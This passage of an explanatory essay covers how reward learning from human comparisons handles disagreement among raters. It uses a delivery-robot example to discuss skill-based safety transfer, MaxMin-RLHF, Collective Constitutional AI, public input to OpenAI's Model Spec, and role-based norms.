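$$\frac{T - 1}{N + T}.$$

Here $N$ is the smallest number of courses that lie between any two courses on which raters disagree, as ordered in the group's own ranking. With 100 courses and at least 50 between every disputed pair, a share above 66 per cent is enough. If some disputed pair are neighbours in that ranking, the threshold rises to 99 per cent. A smaller group can still pull the scores towards its own goals, since the formula gives only the share that guarantees complete control.

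This matters when the operator reuses the reward model for a new job. Suppose most raters wanted food delivered quickly, and the robot now carries library books, with a new reward for quiet driving. Adding the old reward model to the new reward carries over the ban on hitting people, but also the old raters' preference for speed. Giving the old model a low weight would weaken the ban, while giving it a high weight would make the robot rush.

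Lin and Brown combine learned behaviours instead of rewards. A neural network, the encoder, takes 16 comparisons by the same person and summarises her goals in four numbers. A reward model and a policy both take these numbers as input, so changing them changes the robot's style, for example from a fast courier's to a cautious one's. Lin and Brown call these styles skills. A second policy then learns the new job by choosing a skill at each step. It trains only on the new reward, which does not measure safety, but it can act only through the skills, all of which have learned to avoid what the raters rejected. An extra term in training discourages it from choosing numbers unlike those the encoder normally produces, because no comparisons have shaped the robot's behaviour for such numbers.

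They tested two versions on six simulated tasks, such as steering a ball to a target around hazards. In the table, a reward of 1 is what an agent achieved when it knew the true safety penalty, and a cost of 1 is the harm done by an agent that ignored safety:

| Training | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| New reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| New reward and true safety penalty | 1.00 | 0.01 |
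| New reward and a model of separate safety comparisons | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| New reward and a model of mixed comparisons, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills, with a reward model | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Skills, learned directly from comparisons | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The skills removed nearly all the harm while reducing reward only modestly. They were also less affected when one group supplied ten times as much data as each of the others. Averaged over ten different weights, the cost rose from 0.35 to 0.45 when the rewards were added together, but only from 0.02 to 0.03 and 0.04 for the two skill-based versions. Some of the ten weights were poor choices that a careful developer would reject, but on a real street she couldn't see the true cost, so she might not know which ones they were.

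The version with a reward model did worse than its average on the task with randomly placed hazards, where it still caused 17 per cent as much harm as the agent that ignored safety. The method in the third row of the table did best of all those that learned from comparisons. An operator who can still question raters should therefore ask about safety separately, as Safe RLHF does, and keep Lin and Brown's method for old data whose raters were not asked that question.

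The theorem doesn't fully explain the results either, because the experiments used a penalty of $K = 10$, far below the 128 that guarantees agreement on a 64-step clip. Larger penalties made it hard for the agents that generated the data to explore. The method probably worked anyway because unsafe clips often contain several unsafe steps and raters' goals seldom conflict as much as they could.

Lin and Brown also ran a small test with language. Two simulated users ranked replies about birds, dogs and cats differently, but both rejected abusive replies. One of the users supplied 80 per cent of the data. On new rankings, the skill-based agent never chose an abusive reply and earned a reward of 0.75, while an agent trained on the new reward alone earned 0.95 but chose an abusive reply 24 per cent of the time.

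### Do people agree on what is unsafe?

Lin and Brown labelled all their data with a program that applied the same definition of "unsafe" for every simulated user. The experiments therefore show what happens if people agree, and Lin and Brown acknowledge that real raters may not. When they reversed some of the labels at random, the agents became less safe but did their tasks about as well as before, so an operator who watched only delivery times would not notice the drop in safety.

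Kazantzidis and colleagues' racing experiment and Aroyo and colleagues' chatbot ratings suggest that raters agree more about some kinds of danger than others. Raters would probably agree that a robot mustn't knock people down, but disagree about how close to them it may pass.

The theorem gives no protection on a question like that. If only the wheelchair users regard a gap of forty centimetres as unsafe, raters are no longer unanimous, and the small minority is outvoted as before. Raising the wheelchair users' own penalty from 10 to 10,000 doesn't change the result, because a large $K$ works only by making all raters vote the same way.

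Lin and Brown discuss a milder kind of disagreement, in which people have the same idea of harm but tolerate different amounts of it. The raters then unanimously reject only harm that exceeds the most permissive rater's limit, so that rater sets the standard. If some people would accept one obstruction per trip and others would accept five, the shared rule is "no more than five".

Combining skills can break even that rule. For example, one skill might block people at the start of a street and another might block them at the end. Each causes one obstruction, but a robot that switches between them halfway may cause two. Lin and Brown suggest making the robot use each skill for longer before switching, which limits the problem but leaves the robot less free to adapt to the new job.

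### Giving the minority more weight

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues propose a different goal in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). Their method sorts raters into groups by the pattern of their answers, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the policy to make the worst-off group as well off as possible:

$$\max_\pi \min_g U_g(\pi),$$

where $U_g$ is the predicted welfare of group $g$. A silent robot gives the two groups 1 and −10, and a humming one gives both 0, so the method would choose the hum. In tests on language models with groups that the researchers had constructed, they report that it raised the minority's win rate by over 33 per cent without making the majority worse off.

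The rule is vulnerable to small groups with extreme views. If one resident in a thousand found any humming unbearable and put the loss at 20, the rule would switch to silence, and the 40 per cent who need to hear the robot would lose 10 each. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. The rule would also give people a reason to exaggerate their losses.

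It is difficult to compare rewards between groups, because preference comparisons leave the zero point of each group's reward undefined. The developer has to put the rewards on a common scale, and her choice of scale may determine which groups the method protects.

Using a separate model for each group avoids having to combine their judgements. Lin and Brown's encoder comes from work by Poddar and colleagues on personalising a model's behaviour to each user. Personalisation suits a chatbot that some people want to be brief and others chatty. It doesn't help when the user's preference harms somebody else, as with the man who wants a cruel message to his former wife. The robot also can't behave differently for each person within earshot. But it could hum by day and go quiet under bedroom windows at night when nobody is nearby. The operator would then have to record the time and place with every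 clip, which would give the model part of the hidden context.

Conitzer and colleagues recommend that developers use social choice theory to handle disagreement among raters. The operator can't use the theory to decide whose sleep or safety matters more, but she can use it to see what result each voting rule produces from the same votes. She could then choose a rule openly and defend it to the council, which is better than accepting the one built into standard code.

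### Asking the public

Developers have also asked members of the public what rules a model should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 Americans used Polis, an online platform where people propose short statements and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

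Polis sorts participants into groups by how they vote and looks for statements that all the groups support. It scores each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement, so a large group can't outvote a smaller one by numbers alone. A statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 20 per cent in another scores 0.18, while one with 60 per cent in both scores 0.36.

The researchers merged similar statements, rewrote them as principles and trained a model on them with Constitutional AI. The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly half. They put more emphasis on objectivity, and one was that answers should be accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's on a test covering nine social categories, and did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

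Choosing statements by consensus leaves the most contested questions unanswered. The groups disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, so the public constitution contains no position on it. Similarly, a robot's operator could expect overwhelming support for "be considerate to everyone" but would still not know whether the robot should hum.

In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from various countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions and explain their choices. It then compared their rankings with those of a model applying its existing Model Spec. The rankings largely agreed, and OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes to the document. It adopted some, mostly clarifications, but held back others. For example, it didn't adopt a proposal to allow political content tailored to particular audiences, because of the risk of manipulation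 at scale.

That may well have been the right decision, but it shows that OpenAI held the power. It wrote the questions, interpreted the answers and decided which changes to accept. Anthropic's participants had more influence over the text, but the text applied only to an experimental model. A delivery company could go further by committing beforehand to follow certain results, for instance by agreeing that its robots will hum if most blind residents ask for it.

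### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that combining preferences is the wrong goal. Preferences leave out much of what people value and why. People often construct them on the spot, and may have no settled way of trading one value against another. The researchers would instead have an AI system follow norms suited to its social role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in that role.

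A person's preference about tonight's bus journey can differ from their judgement about how bus drivers should behave. Suppose forty passengers want to get home and one person is waiting at the next stop. If they all voted, the majority would choose to drive past. But stopping is part of the driver's job, and most of the forty would agree to that rule in advance, since any of them might be the one waiting tomorrow.

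The same distinction could change the dispute about the robot. The woman above the pavement chooses silence when asked which clip she prefers. But if she is asked what rule she could accept knowing that she might one day lose her sight, she may agree to a soft hum whenever a pedestrian is close. Negotiation can also produce options that no rater has seen, such as a robot that stays silent on an empty street.

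One difficulty is who negotiates. The company has lawyers and the council has officials, while the blind man may have to take a day off work to attend. Small children can't attend at all. If everyone has to agree, a single stubborn party, including the company, can block any change. If not, they need a voting rule for the cases they can't settle, which brings back all the problems of voting. Some philosophers would ask instead what people could reasonably accept, but then somebody has to judge what is reasonable.

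The agreement also has to become a training signal. The parties could write it down as rules for a judge model or a set of penalties to enforce, but rules usually have gaps and loopholes. People will also interpret the rules differently. "Hum when a pedestrian is close" doesn't define "close", so raters would still have to label examples, and blind raters might label a pedestrian as close at a greater distance than other raters would.

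Even so, raters would now judge whether the robot had kept to the agreement, rather than which robot they would like. People with opposite interests can agree on that, as rival football supporters sometimes do about a foul. The operator could check by asking the same raters both questions about the same clips. If they agreed much more often about compliance than about preference, most of their disagreement would have been about what they wanted from the robot, which is for the negotiators to settle. If they agreed no more often about compliance, the rule would probably need clearer wording before anyone trained a robot on it.
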